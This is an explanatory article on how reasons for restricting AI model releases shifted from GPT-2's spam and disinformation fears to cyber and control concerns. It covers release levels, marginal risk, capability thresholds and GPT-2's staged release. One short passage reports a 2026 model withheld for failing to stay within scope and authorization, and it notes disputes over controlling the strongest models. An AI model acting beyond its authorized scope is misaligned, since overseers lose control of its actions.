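# How the reasons for restricting the release of AI language models have changed

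## What release means and what a case for restricting it must show

Since 2019, companies that build AI language models have at times withheld them from the public, or let only selected people use them, because they feared that release would cause harm. The harms they cite have changed. In 2019, OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, warned of machine-written spam and fake news. Companies later cited biological weapons and hacking, and by late 2026 employees of leading companies were arguing over whether anyone could control the strongest models.

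A language model is a program that predicts what text is likely to follow a given text. Its developer runs it over an enormous body of writing and adjusts its many internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions become good. Further training makes the model answer questions, write software or operate other programs, and makes it refuse some requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the hardware to run them can use the model without the developer knowing, and can train it further until the refusals disappear.

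### From internal use to open weights

Release means making a model available, in any form, to people outside the organisation that built it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gave the standard account of those forms, a scale of six levels:

- A fully closed system is one that only its developer can use. Outsiders may not know that it exists.
- In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller versions first and watches for harm before publishing larger ones.
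- With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and people use it through a website, as they use ChatGPT.
- An API, or programming interface, lets other people's software send queries to the model. The weights stay with the developer, who can log the traffic, cap it or cut a customer off.
- A downloadable model is one whose weights people can copy to their own machines.
- A fully open system comes with its training data and code as well.

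These levels mix two separate choices. Staging is about when people get access, while hosting and downloading are about what they get. A third choice, which Solaiman calls gating, is who gets access, and a developer can gate a website, an API or a download. In November 2026, OpenAI let only a few customers it had vetted use a model designed to find and attack weaknesses in software, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The developer does not always choose who gets access. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026, its chief executive told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

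The sharpest break on the scale of release comes when a developer publishes a model's weights, because a company can close an API but cannot recall copies of a file. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists this inability among the properties that distinguish open weights. A developer can still widen access in stages before that point. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and an API, and finally to open release. The stated reason was dual-use risk, meaning that the same ability can serve good and bad ends. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, co-wrote the framework, so this is partly a developer's account of its own conduct.

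Release also differs from access in practice, because people need resources and skill to use what a developer has made available (*Beyond Release*, 2025). For example, the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has.

At the closed end, a model that nobody outside the developer can use may still be used heavily inside it. A spokesperson for Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival and the maker of the Claude models, told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A restriction on release limits outsiders but not the developer, which matters a great deal once the feared harm comes from the model's own behaviour.

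### The main restrictions, 2019 to 2026

- February 2019: OpenAI withholds the full version of its model GPT-2 over possible misuse, then publishes it in stages until November, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts.
- 2020: OpenAI offers GPT-3 through an API and keeps the weights.
- Early 2023: Meta limits the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, a limit that Kapoor and colleagues cite as a case of how hard such rules are to enforce.
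- 2023–2024: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish policies that tie stronger safeguards to defined levels of dangerous ability.
- April 2026: Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview, a model adept at finding software flaws, to selected partners only.
- June 2026: Anthropic shuts off two newer models after a US order against use by foreign nationals, which, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), it said it could not reliably apply.
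- 26 June 2026: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, as reported by O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.
- September 2026: OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the company's words to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization".
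- 5 November 2026: OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers.
- 24 November 2026: Mills reports a dispute inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to release their strongest models at all.

In the middle period, few companies announced a model and declared it too dangerous to release, but they did not publish everything. Solaiman found that limits on language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for large models from large companies. According to The Decoder, most of the industry chose to test its models, add safeguards and then release them.

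### Five premises

A case for restricting a model needs five premises:

1. Capability: the model can do the harmful thing, or can help a person do it.
2. Use: someone would use it that way, or the model would act that way by itself.
3. Added harm: the harm exceeds what is possible without this release.
4. Effect: the restriction prevents the harm, or delays it long enough to be useful.
5. Balance: the gain outweighs the cost to research, users and competition.

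The argument for restricting release depends on all of them. Even conclusive proof that a model can write a convincing fraudulent email establishes only capability.

Capability is the easiest part of the case to test, though open weights make it harder. Evaluators can count a hosted model's refusals and monitoring as part of the product. Tse and colleagues argue that evaluators of open-weight models have to measure what a well-equipped outsider could extract after retraining the model, because refusals offer little lasting protection if a few steps of training can remove them.

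Evidence about how a model would be used is mostly evidence about people, such as how many want to cause the harm in question, how skilled they are, and what stops them now. Developers have tended to skip this. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observed that companies seemed to ask whether a capability could possibly cause large-scale harm and gave less thought to how likely that was. It is also not enough to count the experts who have bad intentions, because one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. If the concern is that a model will act harmfully by itself, the evidence has to come from the model's behaviour, because the harm doesn't depend on a malicious user.

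Whether a restriction has any effect depends on whether the weights leak and what rivals release. Solaiman records that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. If *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is right that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, then a company that keeps its weights private delays open access to similar capabilities by roughly that long, or longer if other companies hold back too. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair software, but if nobody uses it, it only postpones the harm. Governments face a similar problem, and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a state could implement a ban on open weights at all.

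People who agree about every danger of releasing a model can still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh them. Kapoor and colleagues list the benefits of open weights: more people deciding what a model may do, more innovation, faster science, outside scrutiny and a less concentrated market. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and argues that government restriction currently threatens innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security. That conclusion requires an estimate of the harm, just as the opposite one does. How much benefit is lost also depends on the restriction, since giving vetted researchers access sacrifices much less than withholding the model entirely. Accordingly, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, compare the risks and benefits of open-sourcing with other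 ways of pursuing the same goals.

### Marginal risk

Added harm has a literature of its own, under the name of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. They propose six steps for assessing it. Take spear-phishing, fraudulent email tailored to one victim:

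1. Identify the threat: who would send the emails, with what resources, and how.
2. Establish the existing risk: how much spear-phishing goes on without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given that background. A filter that catches a bad email whoever wrote it has already dealt with part of the problem.
5. Ask how easily new defences could meet the new risk, including defences that use the same models.
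6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they scored seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They stress that the incomplete studies do not, on their own, show an increased risk from open models, though this does not make them wrong. In their own two trial assessments, they judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models had made such pictures much easier for non-experts to produce and defences were weak. They based the low rating on the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

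An example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison matters. Suppose criminals attempt some kind of break-in 1,000 times a year.

| Best tool available to them | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary software | 100 |
| A model that anyone can already download | 150 |
| The new model | 160 |

The new model raises successes by 60 per cent compared with web search, but by under 7 per cent compared with the model already in circulation. A test that uses only the first comparison will produce an alarming result. Fifty of the sixty extra break-ins will happen whatever the developer decides, because criminals can already use the existing model. Suppose also that a restriction keeps the new model from half of these criminals, and that an equally good open model appears after nine months. The restriction then averts five break-ins a year for nine months, or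 fewer than four in all. At $20,000 each, that is $75,000, which hardly justifies keeping a useful model from everyone else. Averting the same number of successes would justify a great deal if a single one could kill thousands of people.

The success rate can also understate the increase in successful crimes. If the new model makes the crime so easy that attempts rise to 1,500, there would be 240 successes, 90 more than with the public model. An experiment that measured only the rate per attempt would have missed most of that increase.

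The baseline also changes with each release. If six releases each add ten successes per thousand, each increase looks minor compared with the previous model, but together they raise the figure from 100 to 160. Tse and colleagues object that small increases compound in this way over successive releases, and want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. This is a good objection to always comparing a model with the last one. It is a weaker reason to withhold the sixth model once five are out, because withholding it can prevent only the last ten successes per thousand.

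Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no way to weigh benefits against risks, so it cannot by itself settle a release decision. It covers only known kinds of misuse, and they set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) nevertheless described a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right measure for open models. But *Open Technical Problems* still calls it unclear how much extra risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones, and Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations fail to make the comparison systematically.

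### Capability thresholds

In practice, the large developers rely on a simpler method, the capability threshold. This is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or withhold a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it the most common approach in company safety frameworks.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish a capability threshold from two other kinds. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model; the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup>. That number is easy to measure but is a poor measure of danger. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion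 per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to depend on such a figure, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

Ability is still only a proxy for risk. A test can show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but the questions about use and added harm are for the company to settle earlier, when it sets that threshold. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), places its thresholds where a capability would bring "a meaningful increase in risk of severe harm", and defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The same evaluation criticizes OpenAI for never explicitly linking the thresholds to that definition.

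Developers can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" but released it to vetted customers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that frameworks with such thresholds specify what developers must do as capability rises, but little about who may have access to the model.

### Grounds, motives and framings

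A ground is the harm or reason that a developer or government names to justify a restriction. It is a claim about the world, and the five premises apply to it. Developers and governments can give different grounds for restricting the same models, and those grounds need different evidence. For example, some US officials worry that American companies might come to depend on Chinese open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Evidence about whether users can remove the models' safeguards would neither support nor weaken that worry.

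When critics in 2019 called the withholding of GPT-2 a publicity stunt, they made a claim about OpenAI's motive. The danger could have been real even if they were right. In a 2026 passage quoted by The Decoder, the developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected Anthropic's caution over Claude Mythos Preview to be warranted. Motives are hard to infer from conduct. Solaiman notes that developers may withhold the same training details to prevent misuse, to protect intellectual property or to stay ahead of competitors. Commercial interest also pushes companies towards release, as the employees who spoke to Mills feared. A suspect motive does not refute a company's test results, but it is a reason to want outside confirmation of them.

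A framing is a choice of words for facts that may not be in dispute. O'Brien reports that the investor David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and in effect announced "a cyber weapon called Mythos". Anthropic presented the same ability as a means for defenders to find and repair flaws. People expect a state to control weapons and assume that someone is waiting to use them, so calling the model a weapon can lead an audience to accept the premise about use before anyone has offered evidence for it.

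## Spam, impersonation and disinformation

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in a post titled *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company had trained the model on the text of 8 million web pages and found that it could continue almost any opening in fluent English. Given two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news report featuring a biologist called Jorge Pérez. But the model was unreliable, and some samples described fires burning under water. Cockburn (2019) reported in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* that the unicorn story took ten attempts, and that OpenAI put the success rate at about half even on subjects that the training text covered heavily, such as Brexit.

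OpenAI listed four malicious uses for such a model:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- automating abusive or fake posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing

It published a much smaller version of the model, code for generating text with it, and a technical paper. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI's argument was mostly about cost. It wrote that language models, together with tools for faking images, audio and video, were making it cheaper to produce fake content and wage disinformation campaigns. Political groups already used fake accounts and dedicated teams to harass people online. OpenAI only had to assume that such groups would do more if each message cost less, even if GPT-2's false claims were no more convincing than a person's.

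OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that restricting its release would limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Its staff also wanted practice for more dangerous future models, which is a separate argument from the one about spam and fake news.

### How "too dangerous to release" became the press phrase

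OpenAI's announcement refers to "malicious applications" of GPT-2 but does not contain the words "too dangerous to release". By the next day, the headline of Cockburn's article in *The Independent* had attributed those words to the model's creators, although every statement by OpenAI that Cockburn quoted was milder. The full headline of Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* also contained the phrase. It is unclear who used it first. By November, a headline from The Verge, which Slashdot reposted as *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous*, presented the judgement as something OpenAI had said.

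The alarm in the press about GPT-2 came partly from OpenAI itself. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review for *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) that the team had found it quite easy to generate malicious-seeming content. OpenAI also let reporters try the model, and Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* summarised the company's fear that it could become a weapon for mass-producing fake news. Readers were already worried about deepfakes (synthetic images and videos of things that never happened), and IEEE Spectrum described how that worry affected the reception of GPT-2.

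But Clark was mostly talking about the future. He gave the technology "one or two years" to mature to the point where people could use it for propaganda. The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* opened by calling the program too dangerous for public consumption, but it also quoted him as saying that OpenAI was "not sounding the alarm", though two or three more years of progress might change that. The opening line turned a forecast about GPT-2's successors into a claim about GPT-2. The computer scientist Mitchell called the headline overwrought. Releasing GPT-2 nine months later without disaster would refute the claim that it was too dangerous to release, but not a statement that OpenAI was unsure and wanted time to look, since a quiet nine months was one of the results it might have expected.

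### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters (also called weights). It published the four models one at a time.

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's case for releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Lets researchers experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Less open to misuse than the full model; many others could already train an equivalent |
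| August | 774 million | 50% | Several good uses seen, and no misuse found |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Barely more credible to readers than the August model; no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI's early posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.)

From May, OpenAI shared the unreleased sizes with selected partners, and by August it had agreements with four institutions. Cornell University studied how readers respond to the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the models. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the text, and the University of Oregon worked on bias. OpenAI also published about 250,000 samples of text from each size, including the ones it was withholding, so that anyone could study the output.

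OpenAI set out most of what it learned in a report by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, published in August and updated in November. Most of its authors worked at OpenAI, so the company was largely assessing its own decision, although the Cornell and Middlebury teams wrote up their own results in appendices.

### How credible the text was

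Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran the main experiments on readers. In the earlier one, GPT-2 continued a real *New York Times* article from its first paragraph or two. Each of the three larger sizes produced 20 continuations, and a person picked the most readable three or four. Readers found the picks from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 per cent of the time. The figure for the two larger models was around 75 per cent, statistically similar to that for real *Times* articles. When OpenAI reported the work in August, it gave a wider gap for one group of readers, with 72 per cent judging the synthetic articles credible and 83 per cent the real ones.

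The hand-picking was deliberate. It imitated a disinformation operation in which a person runs the model and chooses what to post. It also hid how bad the rest of the output was, so in October Kreps and McCain repeated the study without any human selection:

1. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all from the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship.
2. A program removed stray text such as advertisements.
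3. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4.
4. The researchers added the three ratings and scaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant, though the full model produced more stories with perfect marks, 19 against 14. Some readers noticed absurdities, and one complained that the story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Others explained the errors away, and believability influenced them more than accuracy did. Several suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

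OpenAI cited the small final increase, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to publish the full model. This is the marginal-risk comparison, with OpenAI's own August release as the baseline. That release had brought a larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, two months before Kreps and McCain reported those scores, although their results from hand-picked samples had already pointed in the same direction. The total increase from the May model was 0.84 points, a small example of the compounding that Tse and colleagues warn about.

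A credibility score also doesn't measure harm. A reader who finds a story believable may soon forget it, and the October survey compared the models with each other rather than with a hired propagandist's writing.

That second comparison comes from *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, in which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence built a model called Grover. Its largest version had the same size and design as GPT-2, but they trained it on 120 gigabytes of news and made it easier to steer. The user specifies a website, a date and a headline, such as one linking vaccines to autism, and Grover writes the article in that website's style. It can then invent an author and improve the headline.

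Paid raters scored 100 articles from each of four groups: real news, Grover's imitations of it, articles from known propaganda sites, and Grover's versions of those. They rated Grover's ordinary news worse than real news, but they rated its propaganda more trustworthy than the human originals, 2.42 against 2.19 out of 3. They were judging whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is largely a matter of style. The result is therefore good evidence that a model could make crude propaganda look like journalism, but weaker evidence that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

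### Does publishing the generator help to catch it?

Zellers and colleagues disagreed with OpenAI's conclusion. They treated fake news as a contest between an adversary, who generates articles, and a verifier, who tries to tell them from real ones. The verifier could study any amount of real news but only 5,000 of the adversary's articles, because a platform that has just discovered a fake-news site will have few examples from it. With these limits, the best existing detectors were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Grover itself, retrained as a detector, was right 92 per cent of the time.

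A language model picks each word partly at random from those it rates as likely, so small errors build up and the text drifts further from anything a person would write. The usual remedy is to forbid unlikely words, but their absence also helps reveal that a machine wrote the text. A strong detector can learn both patterns. Zellers and colleagues therefore argued that the public release of strong generators was important for defence, and planned to release Grover. They too released their model gradually, holding back the larger versions at first.

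OpenAI's own tests weakened the argument that defenders need access to a model to detect its text. Its researchers built a detector from RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words and is not designed to write. The detector identified text from the full GPT-2 with about 95 per cent accuracy and consistently did better than one built from a GPT-2 of equal capacity. If that holds generally, defenders need plenty of samples from a generator more than they need the generator itself, and a developer can publish samples while keeping the weights private, as OpenAI did in May.

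Samples of a model's output are less useful for detection once an adversary retrains the model. The Middlebury team trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and got propaganda that kept largely to each ideology. Grover's detector, which had not seen these versions, missed most of their output. Someone who has the weights can make such variants in advance and train a detector on their output. This is an advantage of having the weights, but Middlebury had them under an agreement with OpenAI, without a public release. Such agreements are hard to make at scale. Solaiman and colleagues described extensive negotiations with each partner and could offer no standard procedure.

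Even 95 per cent accuracy was too low for a platform to act on a detector's results automatically. If machines wrote 1 per cent of a million posts, a detector that classified 95 per cent of each kind correctly would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts. It would also wrongly flag 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would flag only 990 human posts, and about nine in ten flagged posts would be machine-written. In August, OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accuracy.

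The RoBERTa detector was also less accurate on short texts. It passed 90 per cent accuracy only at around 70 words, and many social media posts are shorter than that. Text from larger models was harder to detect. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs correctly recognised 88 per cent of the smallest model's least constrained text and 74 per cent of the full model's. In work that Solaiman and colleagues review, unaided crowdworkers performed at about the level of chance, while a tool that highlighted suspiciously predictable words raised untrained readers' detection rate from 54 to 72 per cent.

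The Middlebury team found that Grover's detector missed nearly all machine-written text but almost never misclassified human writing as machine-written. It could therefore help to find disinformation campaigns, even though it was little use for judging individual posts. If it flagged even one or two per cent of the posts from a single network of accounts, investigators would have grounds for suspicion.

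### Who tried to misuse GPT-2

OpenAI sorted potential abusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little of either, such as the internet trolls who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages. The middle tier was programmers able to build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier was well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for governments.

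OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including a few who announced plans to do so but showed little understanding of machine learning. They found no actual misuse and no one sharing malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media coverage of the announcement had caused the discussion, which had died down by the May release. OpenAI's warning therefore probably produced some of the interest in misuse that its staff then monitored.

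This finding covers the lower two tiers fairly well but provides almost no evidence about the top one, because governments do not announce their plans on forums. The report mentions several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but does not specify their purposes. OpenAI therefore wrote in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

There are two possible explanations for the lack of observed misuse. The restriction might have worked, by keeping the largest model from people who would have abused it. Or few people wanted a program that wrote fluent but erratic text. The smaller models help show which explanation is right, because anyone could download them after their releases in February, May and August. If spammers had been eager for machine-written text, some should have started building tools around the 355-million model, whose hand-picked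 stories two-thirds of readers found credible. The monitors saw nobody do so. This favours the second explanation, though nine months is a short time, and Solaiman and colleagues noted that criminal operations are slow to adopt new tools.

They also said that an easy public service for mass-producing text might change this. In 2019 it was still hard to make GPT-2 write usable messages consistently without a person checking them, which gave someone a reason to build such a service. They compared it to the deepfake app and to LOIC, a simple program for flooding websites with traffic, both of which let people without technical skill carry out attacks.

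### How hard it was to copy

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group fast.ai estimated the cost of copying GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had ten times as many parameters, so Howard calculated that a copy would need about 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone prepared to wait ten months could buy eight processors and train the copy for about $20,000.

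He was about right. In August two master's students at Brown University, neither of whom had worked on language models before, trained a replica and published the weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing, which Google supplied, at about $50,000. They adapted Grover's published code and followed OpenAI's description to rebuild the training data from web links that Reddit users had recommended. The replica performed similarly to the original on most of the standard texts they tried. They said they aimed partly to show that OpenAI's strategy wrongly assumed the model would be hard to replicate.

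Other groups could have released similar models but held back. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Hugging Face kept its large model private, and AI21 Labs limited its public text generator to a size already available. OpenAI's restriction therefore influenced other groups through persuasion rather than secrecy, but this effect lasted only until one capable group disagreed.

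For models of this size, the delay lasted about six months, from February until the Brown students published. By November other organisations had released even larger models, as OpenAI acknowledged, so withholding the full GPT-2 could prevent very little. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of staged release.

The cost of training a model as capable as GPT-2 has since fallen sharply. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), estimated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2. He reported matching its performance in January 2026 for about $73, in three hours on a single machine.

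### Objections in 2019

"You don't need AI to create fake news," Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review on the day of the announcement. He said people could easily do it themselves. Zellers and colleagues agreed that people still wrote most online disinformation by hand. This objection challenges the premise that the model would add harm. OpenAI replied that a model could produce more text, for less money, than any team of writers.

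The reply was only partly true of GPT-2, because someone still had to read the output and throw away the bad half. If a writer needs 30 minutes for an article and an editor needs 3 minutes to check a sample, half of which are usable, each usable article takes 6 minutes of work. These figures are invented, but they show how the model could save most of the writing time and still leave some work for a person.

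Writing is also only part of what a campaign has to pay for. It needs accounts that the platforms don't delete, and it needs an audience. If a campaign spends a fifth of its budget on text and the rest on distribution, cutting the cost of text by four-fifths saves 16 per cent of the budget, and even free text would save only 20. Platforms made distribution harder by looking at signals other than the words, such as how fast an account posts, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. These signals work the same way whether a person or a program wrote the message. Solaiman and colleagues were somewhat reassured by how heavily platforms relied on them, and conceded that a change in how content is produced would not by itself enable major misuse. This was a large concession, because the February argument had rested on the falling cost of content.

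Cheap text could still make possible a campaign that nobody could afford before. MIT Technology Review raised the prospect of fake news tailored to particular groups or even individuals. Paying people to write a separate message for each of a million voters would be far too expensive, so the share of current budgets spent on text is a poor guide to how much such a campaign would save. Whether it would work depends on how much more persuasive tailoring makes the messages, which none of OpenAI's experiments in 2019 measured.

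Howard made the most careful case for release, although he did not fully accept it. He expected the worst threat to come from a foreign government trying to swing an election, and a government can easily afford $100,000. Withholding the model would therefore stop small organisations but not the most dangerous actor. It would also deny people who might detect and answer propaganda the tool they needed, and prevent the public from learning what the model could and could not do. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, made a similar point in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), arguing that secrecy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

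However, Howard valued the warning. Computer security researchers who find a flaw are expected to help others prepare before publishing the details, and he did not want AI to adopt a weaker norm. He was sure that people would use the model maliciously. Releasing it would make that happen sooner, but withholding it would leave fewer defences in place when it did happen. Asked whether OpenAI should publish, he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know."

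OpenAI's evidence supported Howard on who the restriction affected. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release would mainly affect abusers of low and middling ability, but their monitoring had found that those people were making no progress with the models they already had. Most groups that needed OpenAI's copy of GPT-2 lacked the skill to exploit it, since groups with that skill could train their own. The restriction could prevent much misuse only if a sizeable group was able to run a disinformation campaign with a downloaded model but unable to find the $50,000 or two capable students needed to train one, and nobody produced evidence of such a group.

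The restriction did not do much harm either. Developers used the smaller versions to complete computer code, correct grammar and write poetry while they waited for the full one. Researchers cared more that they could not easily replicate and verify OpenAI's work, a complaint recorded by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

The remaining argument for delay was that it gave people time to prepare. In February 2019 Clark forecast that serious use for propaganda was one or two years away, and OpenAI had published everything within nine months. By his estimate, the delay would end before the danger arrived, so it could help only through what people learned in the meantime about detection, readers and abusers. In 2024 Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back on the decision in an essay that Willison (2024) discusses in *GPT-2 five years later*. He compared forecasting AI to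 betting on a financial market, where a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of saying when.

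## Restriction as practice for more dangerous models

OpenAI's staff also withheld GPT-2 to prepare for later models. They expected AI developers to build more dangerous ones, and they wanted researchers to be in the habit of holding models back by then. This reason did not depend on whether anyone would use GPT-2 to write spam, so if they were right, a developer can have good reason to withhold even a harmless model.

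The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will become so capable that publishing some of them would do serious harm.
2. Researchers take years to change their publication norms (their shared expectations about what they publish, when and in how much detail), so they have to start before the danger arrives.
3. What they practise on a weak model will carry over to a strong one.
4. Withholding a model that turns out to be harmless costs little.

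Evidence that GPT-2 was harmless slightly strengthens this argument, since a harmless model is the safest one to make mistakes with. But the four premises would equally justify withholding GPT-2's weaker predecessor, for a month or for ever. Anyone who relies on them also needs a reason to think that restricting this particular model in this particular way would teach people something useful.

### From a research question to an experiment

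The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he expected openness to do mostly good in the short term. But he thought that as advanced AI approached, sharing code and scientific results could make the race between developers closer, leaving the leaders less able to take safety measures that slowed them down.

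Other people worried more about misuse than about AI races or the machines themselves. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, traces the phrase "malicious use of AI" to a 2016 post by the researcher Ian Goodfellow. Goodfellow thought discussions of AI safety focused too much on machines with unintended goals, when people with harmful goals would also have AI.

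*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), written mostly by researchers from Oxford and Cambridge but also by OpenAI staff, called AI a dual-use technology and noted that researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks. It asked whether scientists should delay or withhold some findings for security reasons. It did not answer the question, but it made different degrees of openness a priority for research.

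In its Charter, a statement of principles from the same year, OpenAI said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing safety and policy research would become more important. According to Shevlane, no other prominent laboratory was saying this publicly at the time. OpenAI quoted the clause in the GPT-2 announcement and described its decision as possibly an early instance of those concerns. It hoped that other developers would use the experiment as a case study. One of the malicious-use authors, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" about publication norms, and that doing something about them is harder.

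### What OpenAI's staff said in interviews

Shevlane conducted 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021, most of them about an hour long. He spoke to university researchers, industry researchers and members of OpenAI's policy team, and gave most of them pseudonyms. He met some at conferences and sent bulk emails to researchers who had published conference papers, most of whom never replied. He suspected that those who did reply were unusually interested in AI risk or publishing. Several interviewees seemed to regard him almost as a journalist, and defended the existing way of publishing. He had no free access to OpenAI's internal decision-making. His interviews are therefore good evidence of which arguments people used, but not of how many researchers accepted them.

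A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said that the company withheld GPT-2 because of its potential for malicious use but also as "a symbolic thing". A colleague on the policy team agreed that the decision was partly symbolic. Cameron expected progress to keep speeding up, and thought that if OpenAI did not start changing publication norms "when it will seem like a big joke", it would not be ready to change them five years later, when they would be very important.

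Shevlane concluded that caution about releasing models was both a response to the problem GPT-2 posed and "a solution chasing a problem". Some OpenAI staff already wanted to change how the field published, and GPT-2 gave them an opportunity to do so.

OpenAI staff were also worried about disinformation. People had urged Cameron not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used GPT-2 to write false stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and colleagues who saw them became more alarmed. The elections were over by the time OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, so they cannot explain the decision to restrict its release. But the earlier worry suggests that OpenAI did not invent the danger of disinformation as a pretext for an experiment in publishing.

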